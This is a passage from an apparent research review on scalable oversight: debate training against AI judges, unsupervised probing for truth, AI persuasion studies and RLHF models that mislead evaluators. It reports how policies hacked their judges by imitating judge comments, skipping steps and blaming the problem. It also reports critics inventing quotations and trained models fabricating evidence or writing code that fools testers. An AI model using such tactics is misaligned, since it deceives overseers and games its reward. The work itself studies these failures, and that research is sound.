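Replacing the judge with an answer key raises the peak by 77.30 − 72.63 = 4.67 points, and adding a critic raises it by 74.74 − 72.63 = 2.11 points. The critic therefore recovers about 45% (2.11 / 4.67) of what the policy loses by learning from a weak judge.

This percentage is imprecise. If debate's true peak were at the lower end of its 95% interval (73.69%) and the other two figures stayed the same, the share would be 23%. The answer-key figure comes from a single training run. The researchers put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

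The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because developers can see the peaks only if they have an answer key. Without one, they wouldn't know when to stop the baseline run, and its rising reward would encourage them to continue.

Slower learning may explain part of the delay in hacking, since a policy that learns more slowly may also take longer to discover the judge's weaknesses. To keep the two-player game stable, the researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters and trained the generator on only half of each batch. A baseline run at the same low learning rate would show how much of the delay this explains. Slower learning is a less natural explanation for the higher peak or for the difference in what the policies learned to write.

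In the baseline, the policy learned to add comments imitating the judge or a critic, sound authoritative, skip steps, and claim that the problem was flawed. The imitation appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the policy still took shortcuts and sometimes blamed the problem, but the researchers did not see the other tactics late in training. The judge kept working through the solution step by step.

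Judge hacking also spread easily from one problem to another. When the researchers trained on a fifth of the data, the policy's gains in convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than its gains in solving them. They suggest this may be because a judge has much the same weaknesses on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a policy can learn a trick from a few problems and use it everywhere.

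### Weakening the judge

To widen the gap between policy and judge, the researchers removed the judge's private reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than 50 words. This left the judge barely able to solve problems itself, so it had to rely on what the players wrote. The baseline policy hacked this judge faster than it had hacked the original one. Adding a critic slowed the decline, and adding a rebuttal by the generator slowed it further.

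With the rebuttal, training under the weakened judge reached almost the same accuracy as training with a critic under the normal judge, which had gained nothing from a rebuttal in earlier tests. This suggests that a better procedure can partly make up for a weaker judge. It also adds to Elasky and colleagues' finding about rebuttals, which concerned untrained debaters and judges that could check an argument themselves.

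The debates themselves were less encouraging, because the training had not taught either player to argue honestly. The critic bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the generator had misread the problem. The generator used its rebuttal to accuse the critic, with plenty of bold type and capital letters. Still, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after hearing both sides than after hearing only the critic. The two players' rhetoric may have partly cancelled out, as the theory of self-play predicts.

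The researchers also told the generator to give wrong answers. Training overcame the instruction, because solving the problem correctly was an easier way to win. This is a mild test, since a model that follows a prompt to deceive may be much easier to correct than one that learned to deceive during earlier training.

### When the critic hacks the judge

In early experiments, the critic's objections had no length limit. Because the judge was biased towards long text, the objections grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem, including those the generator had solved correctly. A generator in that position gets almost no reward for being right, so it has little to learn from.

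The researchers fixed this with limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and a penalty for exceeding them. They conclude that judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training unless the rules restrict the players. Even 150 words may be too short to explain a subtle mistake. At that length, the critic also became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate.

One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that mattered. The critic often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because its reward depended on the generator losing. It became just as adversarial as a critic prompted to present the strongest case against the solution. Elasky and colleagues' untrained critics, by contrast, mostly erred by being too generous.

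Another experiment suggests that the critic can learn to recognise wrong answers but has difficulty convincing this judge that they are wrong. The critic learned reasonably well when the researchers used the answer key to reward it for classifying solutions correctly, but progress was slow when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy or that the judge was too resistant to changing its verdict.

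The critic also seems to need training alongside the generator. In preliminary runs with a fixed critic, debate did no better than the baseline and sometimes worse. This conflicts with Arcadia Alignment's result, in which a fixed critic worked about as well as an optimised one. The results may differ because the two methods apply different amounts of optimisation pressure. A fixed critic can be adequate when the generator's output is the best of a few samples, but a long training run gives the generator time to learn what that critic misses.

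### Two other training experiments

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a generator and critic in a similar way, with less reassuring results. The generator solved more problems, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and judge hacking worsened during training.

The Google DeepMind team thinks the difficulty of the tasks explains much of the difference. Wells and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B, which could already solve most of their problems and judge most of the solutions. To leave room for improvement, they limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. In the Google DeepMind runs, the policy still had a lot of mathematics to learn and could earn more reward by learning it. Where the generator already solves nearly everything, tricking the judge may be the main way left for a critic to win. But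 the studies also used different models and training methods, so this explanation remains a guess. If it is correct, judge hacking could get worse as a model masters a task, even if it was under control earlier.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first success with trained debaters, after an earlier attempt by Radhakrishnan produced no significant gain. Their debaters argued about stories hidden from the judge, and each was assigned an answer that was wrong half the time. They trained the debaters with a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. As the debaters became better at winning, the judge became more accurate.

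That result extends Khan and colleagues' finding from selection to training. It is weaker evidence about whether debate produces truthful models, because the debaters didn't choose their answers, and a debater who has to defend a wrong answer can only learn to defend it better. The generator in the mathematics runs could also win by changing its answer, and the rise in its accuracy shows that it often did.

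### What mathematics with checkable answers leaves out

In these experiments, the judge became less accurate when a single persuader was optimised through best-of-16 selection or training. Adding an opponent helped most where the judge could check something, such as a quotation or a step in a calculation, and where the rules kept either side from dominating.

Mathematics is a good place to look for this effect because a competent judge can redo the calculation and find a false step, however confidently the generator presents it. Mathematics problems also involve few popular beliefs like the one about sugar and hyperactivity, so a liar can rarely appeal to what the judge already thinks. The Google DeepMind team expects AI judges to have much more trouble separating sound reasoning from plausible or flattering arguments on questions of value or interpretation.

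This version of the task was harder than it needed to be in one respect, because the judge had to rule on the final answer rather than the reasoning. A solution with a bad step may still reach the right number, so even after a critic exposes the error, the judge has to work out the answer for itself. Debate might do better in domains where finding one error is enough to settle the question.

The gap in ability was also small. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems and the best debate-trained policy about 75%, and both came from the same family of models. Weakening the judge widened the gap, but a direct test of whether judge hacking grows with capability would keep the judge fixed and repeat the experiment with increasingly capable policies. None of these training studies did this. Within a single run, the policy's mathematical skill and its experience of this particular judge increase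 together, so a falling MCC can't be attributed to either one alone.

On tasks without an answer key, developers would also have trouble telling whether they had balanced the game. They could spot a critic that wins almost every debate from its win rate alone, but they couldn't detect a slower decline in the judge's MCC, because calculating the MCC requires the correct answers.

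## Experiments that plant a competing feature

Unsupervised elicitation doesn't use an answer key, but researchers need one to check whether it worked. They first tested it on standard datasets with known answers, where it often recovered the truth. In later experiments, researchers added a second feature to the data, such as a character's opinion, and measured whether the method recovered that feature or the truth.

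### Success on standard datasets

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics, story endings and questions about a passage. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, four points higher than asking the models directly, even after a correction for their tendency to favour one answer. Its accuracy also varied less with the wording of the question, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points across prompts for the same dataset, compared with 6.1 for direct questions.

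The probes seemed to pick up something general. Burns and colleagues trained one probe only on Amazon product reviews, and it averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets. A single contrast pair was sometimes enough to find a good direction, although results from so little data varied a lot.

Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by opening the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but it lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, from 80.4% to 70.9%. The CCS probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the probe apparently detected information that the model's answers no longer reflected. The probe stayed accurate only when it used activations from the part of the model that processes the question. With activations from the part that generates the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.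 Opening the prompt with correct answers had much the same effect on the models, so UnifiedQA may have done worse because the format was unusual, not because it imitated the mistakes.

ICM did better still. Wen and colleagues used it to label examples for pretrained Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion parameters for mathematics and 70 billion for the other tasks. They then fine-tuned the models on those labels or put labelled examples in the prompt, and compared the results with those from other sources of labels:

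| Task | CCS probe | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM | Human or reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which chatbot reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | not tested | 77.0% | 79.7% | 80.5% |

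ICM came within about a point of the reference labels on three tasks. On Alpaca, it beat the human labels, which came from one annotator per example. Five annotators reached only about 60% on the blog task, so ICM brought out an ability in the model that its potential supervisors lacked.

TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, so it is the closest of the four to the sugar question. ICM scored 90.9% on it, which it could not have done if the popular answer were always more salient than the true one.

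Models also learned more from ICM's labels than from equally accurate labels with random errors. Wen and colleagues suspect that this is because ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. This helps when the model understands the task well, but it also means that ICM's mistakes probably have a pattern, which a model can learn more easily than noise. The search can at least recover from bad starting labels. When Wen and colleagues started it with only wrong labels, final accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately.

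They also labelled 5,000 pairs of chat replies with ICM and used them to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched a version trained on high-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus did the scoring, so the comparison can't reveal mistakes this reward model would also make.

ICM did no better than chance on pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun. Wen and colleagues told the model only to judge which poem was better, and mentioning the sun was not part of its concept of a good poem. This is a milder failure than feature-salience bias, because the intended feature was missing from that concept rather than displaced by a competing one.

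### Simpler methods do almost as well

ICM's good results might come from its search for mutually predictable labels, or almost any elicitation method might work well on these tasks. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), tried to find out which by running the same datasets with methods that use less compute and don't score mutual predictability.

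Their simplest method gives the model a few examples with random labels. On Alpaca, one such example brought accuracy to within a point of what correctly labelled examples achieved. On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, four such examples raised accuracy by about 10 and 13 points respectively over asking the question directly. The examples presumably helped by showing the model what kind of task it was doing, since random labels can't have taught it which answers were right.

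Another method, bootstrapping, puts the model's own answers into the next prompt as examples and repeats. On GSM8K, accuracy leveled off at about 61% when the examples had random labels and reached about 68% when they had correct ones. Two rounds of bootstrapping closed much of that gap. Fine-tuning the model on its own direct answers, after removing contradictions, almost matched fine-tuning on the reference labels for Alpaca and GSM8K, but not for TruthfulQA.

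The simple methods fell behind fine-tuning on reference labels when there was more data. GSM8K and Alpaca offer over ten times as many training examples as Wen and colleagues used. Using all of them improved fine-tuning on reference labels by about 10 points, but most of the unsupervised methods gained nothing, and some fell to 50–55% within one or two passes through the data. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM at this scale, partly because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of examples. Still, their result fits the earlier point that a model can learn from more correct labels, but more unlabelled data does not correct a systematic error.

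They also had trouble reproducing ICM, even though they ran the published code with settings that Wen and colleagues had confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had covered 256 examples. On the blog posts, it reached about 65% and then fell to 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems. Stopping the search at its peak would have given respectable accuracy, but finding the peak requires an answer key.

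The consistency check may also have raised ICM's score on TruthfulQA, which makes the 90.9% weaker evidence against popular belief than it looks. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the check for this dataset uses information about which answers to a question share the same truth value. Suppose a question about Europe's largest non-capital city comes with several wrong answers. If the check forces them all to have the same label, one obviously wrong answer is enough to label the rest, including some the model couldn't have judged separately.

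### Random words and a character named Alice

In all these datasets, few other features competed with truth. In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues added competing features to film reviews, questions about passages, and short texts to sort by topic. Their main model was DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. Besides CCS, they tested k-means, a standard clustering method, and principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the direction of greatest variation. For each method, they trained 50 probes that differed only in their random starting points.

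The simplest experiment added "Banana" to the end of half the film-review prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the other half. The methods could tell positive reviews from negative ones before the words were added, but their accuracy then fell to 50%. PCA and k-means sorted the prompts by the added word. Many of the CCS probes did so perfectly, while others did not, depending on their initial weights. A probe trained with labels could still identify the sentiment, so the activations still contained the right answer.

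Both copies of a contrast pair ended in the same word, so a probe had to track the combination of that word and the answer before it, as with the "What" and "Why" questions. Farquhar and colleagues' proofs had left open whether training would find a probe for an arbitrary feature, and here it often did. The design made such a probe easy to find, because the activations came from the end of the text, where the extra word was. An extra word in the middle of a long document might have much less influence.

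The next experiment introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everybody copies. Farquhar and colleagues picked her opinion of each review at random and included it in the prompt. The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. The CCS probes no longer split into two groups, because most now predicted Alice's opinion. With FLAN-T5-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, the methods predicted her opinion only when the prompt repeated it several times.

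Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only be checking whether two words match. The prompt contains the word "positive" or "negative" once in Alice's opinion and once in the proposed answer, so a probe that compares the two words would give the same results as one that had found what Alice believes.

In another version, Alice gave no opinion on the text in question. The prompt instead showed her answering questions about topics correctly, except when the text was about a company. She always got those wrong because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half the CCS probes then gave the wrong answer for companies and the right one for everything else. The probes could not have done this by matching a word in the prompt, so it is the best evidence in the study that a probe can pick up a simulated character's view. It is also the least robust result, because PCA and k-means kept giving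 the correct topic, as did the probes on FLAN-T5-XXL.

### Sensitivity to the prompt

Farquhar and colleagues also changed the prompt without planting a competing feature. On TruthfulQA, they compared a plain question with a prompt that included instructions to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths. One version gave these instructions directly to the reader, and another said they had been given to a Professor Smith. Both versions gave higher accuracy than the plain question on Chinchilla, especially for PCA and k-means. The differences were less systematic on other models.

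Farquhar and colleagues argue that an instruction to be literal shouldn't matter if the methods read the model's knowledge directly. A more charitable reading is that a plain prompt may not get the model to actively evaluate whether the text is true, and Burns and colleagues had warned that CCS works only if it does. Even then, to find the prompt that works best, the developer has to compare the answers with labels.

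CCS and PCA also gave the same answer more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. PCA ignores logical consistency, so the consistency requirement in CCS apparently had little effect on its answers. The answers depended mostly on the contrast pairs and on whatever varied most between their halves.

### Removing a feature by clustering

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito et al., 2024) proposes a remedy that builds on the normalisation step in CCS. The method sorts the contrast pairs into clusters, then subtracts each cluster's averages instead of those of the whole dataset.

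The film reviews show why normalising within clusters can help. Suppose a number in the activations is 1 for positive copies that end in "Banana" and 0 for positive copies that end in "Shed". Ordinary normalisation subtracts the average over all positive copies, which is ½, and leaves +½ and −½, so the number still separates the two words. If the clustering puts the "Banana" prompts in one group and the "Shed" prompts in another, every value in a group equals that group's average, and subtracting it leaves zero. A number that tracks truth still varies within each group, because each group contains both positive and negative reviews.

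Laurito and colleagues conclude that cluster normalisation deals with distracting features but doesn't make probes robust to changes in the prompt. On the CommonClaim dataset with the model Mistral-7B, PCA with cluster normalisation reached 66% with the default prompt and 79% with each of two alternatives. For CCS, the figures were 65%, 74% and 76%. The default prompt was also the worst without cluster normalisation. There was no distracting feature to remove, and Laurito and colleagues think the prompt had changed the knowledge feature itself.

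### A professor's opinion on a mathematics problem

"Banana" and "Shed" are unlikely to appear in a real dataset, so Canavan and colleagues looked for competing features that resemble known problems with language models, such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whoever is speaking. They tested prompting methods as well as probes on Llama 3.1 8B without chat training.

For each GSM8K problem, they showed the model one correct and one incorrect solution, along with the claim that the first was more correct than the second. They then picked one of the two solutions at random and gave it an extra feature, using one feature per experiment:

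| Planted feature | What changed | Accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The prompt adds that a professor gave the same answer as this solution | Fell by over 10 points |
| Punctuation | The solution has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Stayed within 5 points |
| Tense | The solution is in the past or future tense instead of the present | Stayed within 2 points |

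Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion did the most damage because it is the most salient of the three features to the model. This is plausible, but they inferred the order of salience from the damage. Measuring salience independently, such as by how much of the variation in the activations each feature explains, would make the explanation easier to test.

The professor's opinion also differs from the other two features because it is evidence about the correct answer. In ordinary text, a professor's answer to a school maths problem is usually right, so it would be reasonable for a model to lean towards that answer when its own estimate is uncertain. Only the experimenters knew that they had chosen the opinion by coin toss. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from the misleading opinion's effect on the truth feature itself. The user gets the same wrong answer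 either way, but removing a rival feature wouldn't help if the model's own estimate had changed.

Cluster normalisation did not noticeably help with either CCS or PCA in this experiment, possibly because the professor's answer was a different number in every problem, so the prompts had no repeated word to cluster by. The method would have had to group them by which solution the professor supported.

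### Leaning and toxicity

Canavan and colleagues also used features already in the data. The LIAR dataset contains political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The version they used labels each statement for both accuracy and political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. In the prompt, they told the model which of the two to judge.

When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels, as they should. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, the answers of every method except ensembles of PCA probes still matched the leaning labels better. This is the political example from the theory section, with real statements.

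However, an 8-billion-parameter model may not have learned whether many of these statements are true. A senator's claim about a state's budget is hard to check from memory, while its political leaning is often obvious from the wording. If the model hasn't learned the truth, no method can elicit it, and political leaning is one of the few patterns left to find. The result is therefore less surprising, but it is just as worrying, because users would most want the method to indicate that the model lacks the answer to these questions.

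The Civil Comments test avoids this difficulty because the model only had to read a comment and classify it. The comments came from news sites and had labels for several kinds of incivility. The methods did well at identifying toxic comments. But when the task was to identify sexually explicit comments, every method except bootstrapped prompting produced answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. Neither feature is truth in general, but the task was to judge whether a claim about the comment was true, and these methods picked up toxicity, a more prominent feature, rather than explicitness.

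### Confidence where there is no right answer

A method that finds the wrong feature does less harm if its confidence drops on questions it can't answer. To test whether confidence drops, Canavan and colleagues used the larger Llama 3.1 70B and mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that nobody can mark right or wrong, such as views on the right to bear arms. A good method should give correct solutions high scores, incorrect solutions low scores, and opinions intermediate scores.

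They measured how much of the spread in the scores came from mathematics:

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

Here G stands for the mathematics scores and P for the political ones, Var is the variance, and μ_G and μ_P are the average scores. If both groups have the same average and variance, the result is 50%. If the averages are the same but the political scores have a tenth of the variance of the mathematics scores, it rises to 91%. If the variances are equal but the averages are far apart, it drops below 50%.

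All the unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods had results below 60%, though some ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones more than 80% of the time. If the political and mathematics scores had equal averages, a result of 60% would mean that the political scores still had two thirds of the variance of the mathematics scores.

The methods failed in different ways. CCS mostly learned to tell mathematics from politics. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that this difference, though prominent in the mixture, is unrealistic. Bootstrapped prompting was good at mathematics but treated opinions as facts. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the same work on Anthropic's alignment blog, reports that it ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. Each round of bootstrapping uses the previous round's answers as examples, so a slight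 initial bias can become a consistent one.

### When nearly all the examples are safe

Another problem is that people who want to catch rare misbehaviour have few examples of it. Canavan and colleagues tested this with sequences of ten computer commands from an AI agent. In some sequences the agent only worked on a task, while in others it downloaded and ran dummy malware. The researchers scored each method by AUROC, the chance that the method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5.

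When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that relied on those sequences scored above 0.75. The unsupervised methods had already done poorly with a balanced training set. Canavan and colleagues attributed this to salient features such as answer length, which makes it a case of feature-salience bias without a planted feature. Safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths, so a method that sorted by length would not have separated them.

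The data also contained an accidental clue. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but none in the malicious ones, so a method could have scored well by recognising that model's style, without detecting malice.

Imbalanced training data did less harm on mathematics than theory suggests. When every training solution was wrong, CCS and PCA did as well as with balanced data, or better, even though normalisation should have removed information about truth along with information about the last word. Canavan and colleagues call this result surprising and don't explain it. When every training solution was correct, both methods did worse, as expected.

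### Ensembles and easy labels

If truth is not the most salient feature, it might still be the second or the tenth. Canavan and colleagues tried to use this by combining 128 or 256 probes, taken either at random or from the main directions of variation that PCA finds. They set the weights in two ways:

- **By consensus:** each probe joins the ensemble as it is if it agrees with the existing members on more than half the examples, and with its answers reversed if it doesn't.
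- **By easy questions:** each probe gets a weight based on its AUROC on an easy labelled dataset. A probe that scores 0.9 there gets about 20 times the weight of one that scores 0.6.

If many of the directions carry some political leaning, a consensus among them will amplify it, as any majority vote would. The easy questions were statements about which of two numbers is larger, so they give the ensemble an outside reference only for that kind of truth.

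On the political statements, only ensembles of PCA probes picked up accuracy more strongly than political leaning. They didn't help on Civil Comments, where they still mainly picked up toxicity. Rescaling the probes to keep those with the largest scores from dominating the ensemble lowered accuracy on the problems that included a professor's opinion.

The researchers also tested easy-to-hard generalisation, training a probe only on the easy labels from the number comparisons and applying it to the hard task. On the commands, this method did not need the unbalanced training set, and with Llama 3.1 70B it reached an AUROC of 0.87, the best result of any method. But on the political statements, the probe tracked political leaning, as the other methods did, even though the number comparisons have none. Adding the CCS loss on the hard questions to the loss on the easy ones didn't fix this.

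Easy questions that are more like the hard ones might work better. Number comparisons are very different from political claims, and plain political facts with known answers would be closer. Canavan and colleagues tried adding more datasets of simple true and false statements, but early tests on mathematics showed little difference. People may also hold the same mistaken beliefs about closer questions as about the hard ones, and those mistakes would then enter the labels.

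### How a failure can stay silent

In each of these experiments, the researchers could see the failure because they had kept the true labels. Someone using the method on questions that nobody can answer would have no labels to check its output against. Canavan and colleagues give the example of a system for catching AIs that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Developers can't test such a system on the cases it is meant to catch.

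The obvious ways to check a probe without labels can miss a wrong feature. Farquhar and colleagues' proofs showed that a low loss is not evidence that a probe has found truth. Repeating the search from different starting points would have exposed the "Banana" problem, because the CCS probes disagreed with one another, but not the Alice problem, where most of them agreed on the wrong feature. Comparing CCS with PCA would also have missed the Alice problem, since both followed Alice.

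Checking the method on questions with known answers can even lead developers to choose the worse probe. Suppose they have 200 such questions, and popular belief is right about all of them. A probe that tracks popular belief perfectly scores 100%, while a slightly noisy probe that tracks truth scores 95%, so the developers choose the popular-belief probe. On 200 harder questions where popular belief is right only half the time, that probe would get 100 right, and the truth probe would get 190.

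The published results are probably better than a real user would get, because the researchers used labels at several points. Canavan and colleagues chose the model layer on which CCS did best on unmodified mathematics problems, and Wen and colleagues also used the best layer for CCS. Both Canavan and colleagues and Burns and colleagues used labels to decide which end of a probe's scale meant "true". A user without labels would have to guess, and could end up with every answer reversed.

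Planting a feature is one of the few checks that need no answer key. A developer can insert a random opinion into each prompt and count how often the method's answer changes when the opinion does. If the answer changes often, something is wrong, whatever the true answers are. Farquhar and colleagues offer their modified prompts as sanity checks of this kind. Passing them is only weak reassurance, because developers can plant only the features they think of.

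### What planted features can tell us

Because the extra words were planted at random, with no connection to the quality of the film, they must have caused the loss of accuracy. The experimenter also knows the value of the planted feature for every example, and so can show that a probe has found it. An ordinary test would show only that the probe had missed the truth. One clear case is enough to refute the claim that consistency singles out truth in practice.

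Experiments that plant a feature are not enough to estimate how often the error occurs, because the experimenters chose how prominent to make the feature. With FLAN-T5-XXL, Farquhar and colleagues had Alice repeat her opinion until the effect appeared. A real dataset may not contain a feature that prominent. The political statements and news comments are better evidence of how often the error occurs, because their competing features were already in the text, but Canavan and colleagues still selected those datasets for having such features.

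Canavan and colleagues also left ICM out of their stress tests. They used bootstrapped prompting instead because it produces labels of similar accuracy with much less compute, and they tested no method that fine-tunes the model. ICM's mutual predictability might resist a professor's opinion better or worse than bootstrapping does.

A remedy could also pass these tests without solving the problem. In the comments on Shrivastava and colleagues' post, one reader worried that developers would settle for the smallest fix, such as adding training examples until the latest benchmark looked good. Someone replied that the technique should also work on stress tests that other people have built, and shouldn't exploit differences between a benchmark and real use.

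## Measurements of persuasion and feature salience as models advance

Planting a feature can show that a method fails, but finding out whether it will fail more often with future models requires repeating the same measurement across a series of models. Researchers have measured persuasion this way with tens of thousands of people. There is much less evidence on the salience of truth, and it comes from older and mostly smaller models.

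### Size, post-training and prompting

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK chat about a political issue with one of 19 language models, whose task was to persuade them of a particular stance. Participants rated their agreement with that stance from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

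Comparing commercial models doesn't isolate the effect of size, because each company does post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on raw text into an assistant, differently. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave the same conversational training to open models with between half a billion and 405 billion parameters. Among these, each tenfold increase in pretraining compute added 1.83 points of persuasion (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25). Among models with the developers' own post-training, the estimate was 0.32 points (−1.18 to 1.85), an interval too wide to confirm the trend or rule it out.

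Post-training could affect persuasiveness more than model size does. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are probably the same size. The curve fitted to all the models rises by 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, so gaining 3.5 points through scale alone would take about 160 times the compute.

Hackenburg and colleagues also optimised some models for persuasion by training a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change the person's mind. They then used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies, the same best-of-N method that Khan and colleagues used on debaters. This made the open Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive, and made one with 8 billion parameters as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their candidate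 replies were too similar to offer much choice.

Giving facts and evidence was the most effective of eight prompting strategies. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to the person's moral values did less well, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

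A small model can therefore become very persuasive if someone optimises it for persuasion, and debate training optimises models to persuade people.

### Persuasive models made more false claims

The 2025 study also checked 466,769 of the models' claims, mostly with an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals. About 81% were accurate. With post-training held constant, larger models were more accurate as well as more persuasive. Other changes often moved accuracy and persuasion in opposite directions:

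| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks the replies (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Newer GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the most successful conversations (Llama models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |

The false claims themselves probably didn't persuade people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A more likely explanation is that when a model has to produce many facts, it gets more of them wrong.

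In the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training, conversations contained an average of 22.1 checkable claims, 29.7% of which were inaccurate. Across all conditions, the averages were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. The most persuasive combination therefore produced roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with 0.9 across all conditions. An honest debater would struggle to correct that many in a short rebuttal, though a length limit would also leave a dishonest opponent less room to make them.

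### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with skilled persuaders who had a financial stake in the result. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy stances before and after a text conversation of about 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

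| Persuader | Preparation | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research, and a say in choosing the issues | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
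| AI | A prompt to provide information | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. During coaching, the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its prompt, and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by one point, which could be chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI's average.

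The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6).

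That is encouraging for debate, where the rules can set the length. But people hardly noticed inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the participant's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. A debate judge would have the same difficulty unless the opponent pointed out the false claims.

The effect also held for charitable donations. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, talking to the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised them by 6.6 pence.

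Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading offers little protection in debate, because the judge gives a verdict straight away.

The 2026 experiments show how persuasive recent models are, but their results can't be compared with the 2025 curve to measure progress, because the two projects used different issues, prompts and control groups.

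### Training on human approval

Policy opinions have no answer key, so a shift in agreement doesn't show that people accepted a wrong answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used questions with known answers. They used RLHF to train two 7-billion-parameter models. One model answered questions about long passages, and evaluators had three minutes to check its answer against the text. The other wrote programs, and evaluators had ten minutes to read and test them.

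The researchers trained the question-answering model in two versions, with different reward models standing in for the raters. One reward model had learned from human judgments of arguments about such questions, the other from ordinary chat users' preferences. For programming, passing the two simplest tests earned the reward, which imitated the few simple tests that evaluators tended to write. The table gives the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted:

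| Task and reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds, compared with 540 before), so they were not putting in less effort.

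The question-answering model had learned to invent more believable evidence and to stop contradicting itself. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. One of its programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its code was clear enough for the evaluator to find the mistake.

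When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The flaw was therefore in the reward, and training amplified it. Both models were small and the evaluators had little time, so the experiment can't show whether a larger model would have learned to mislead people faster.

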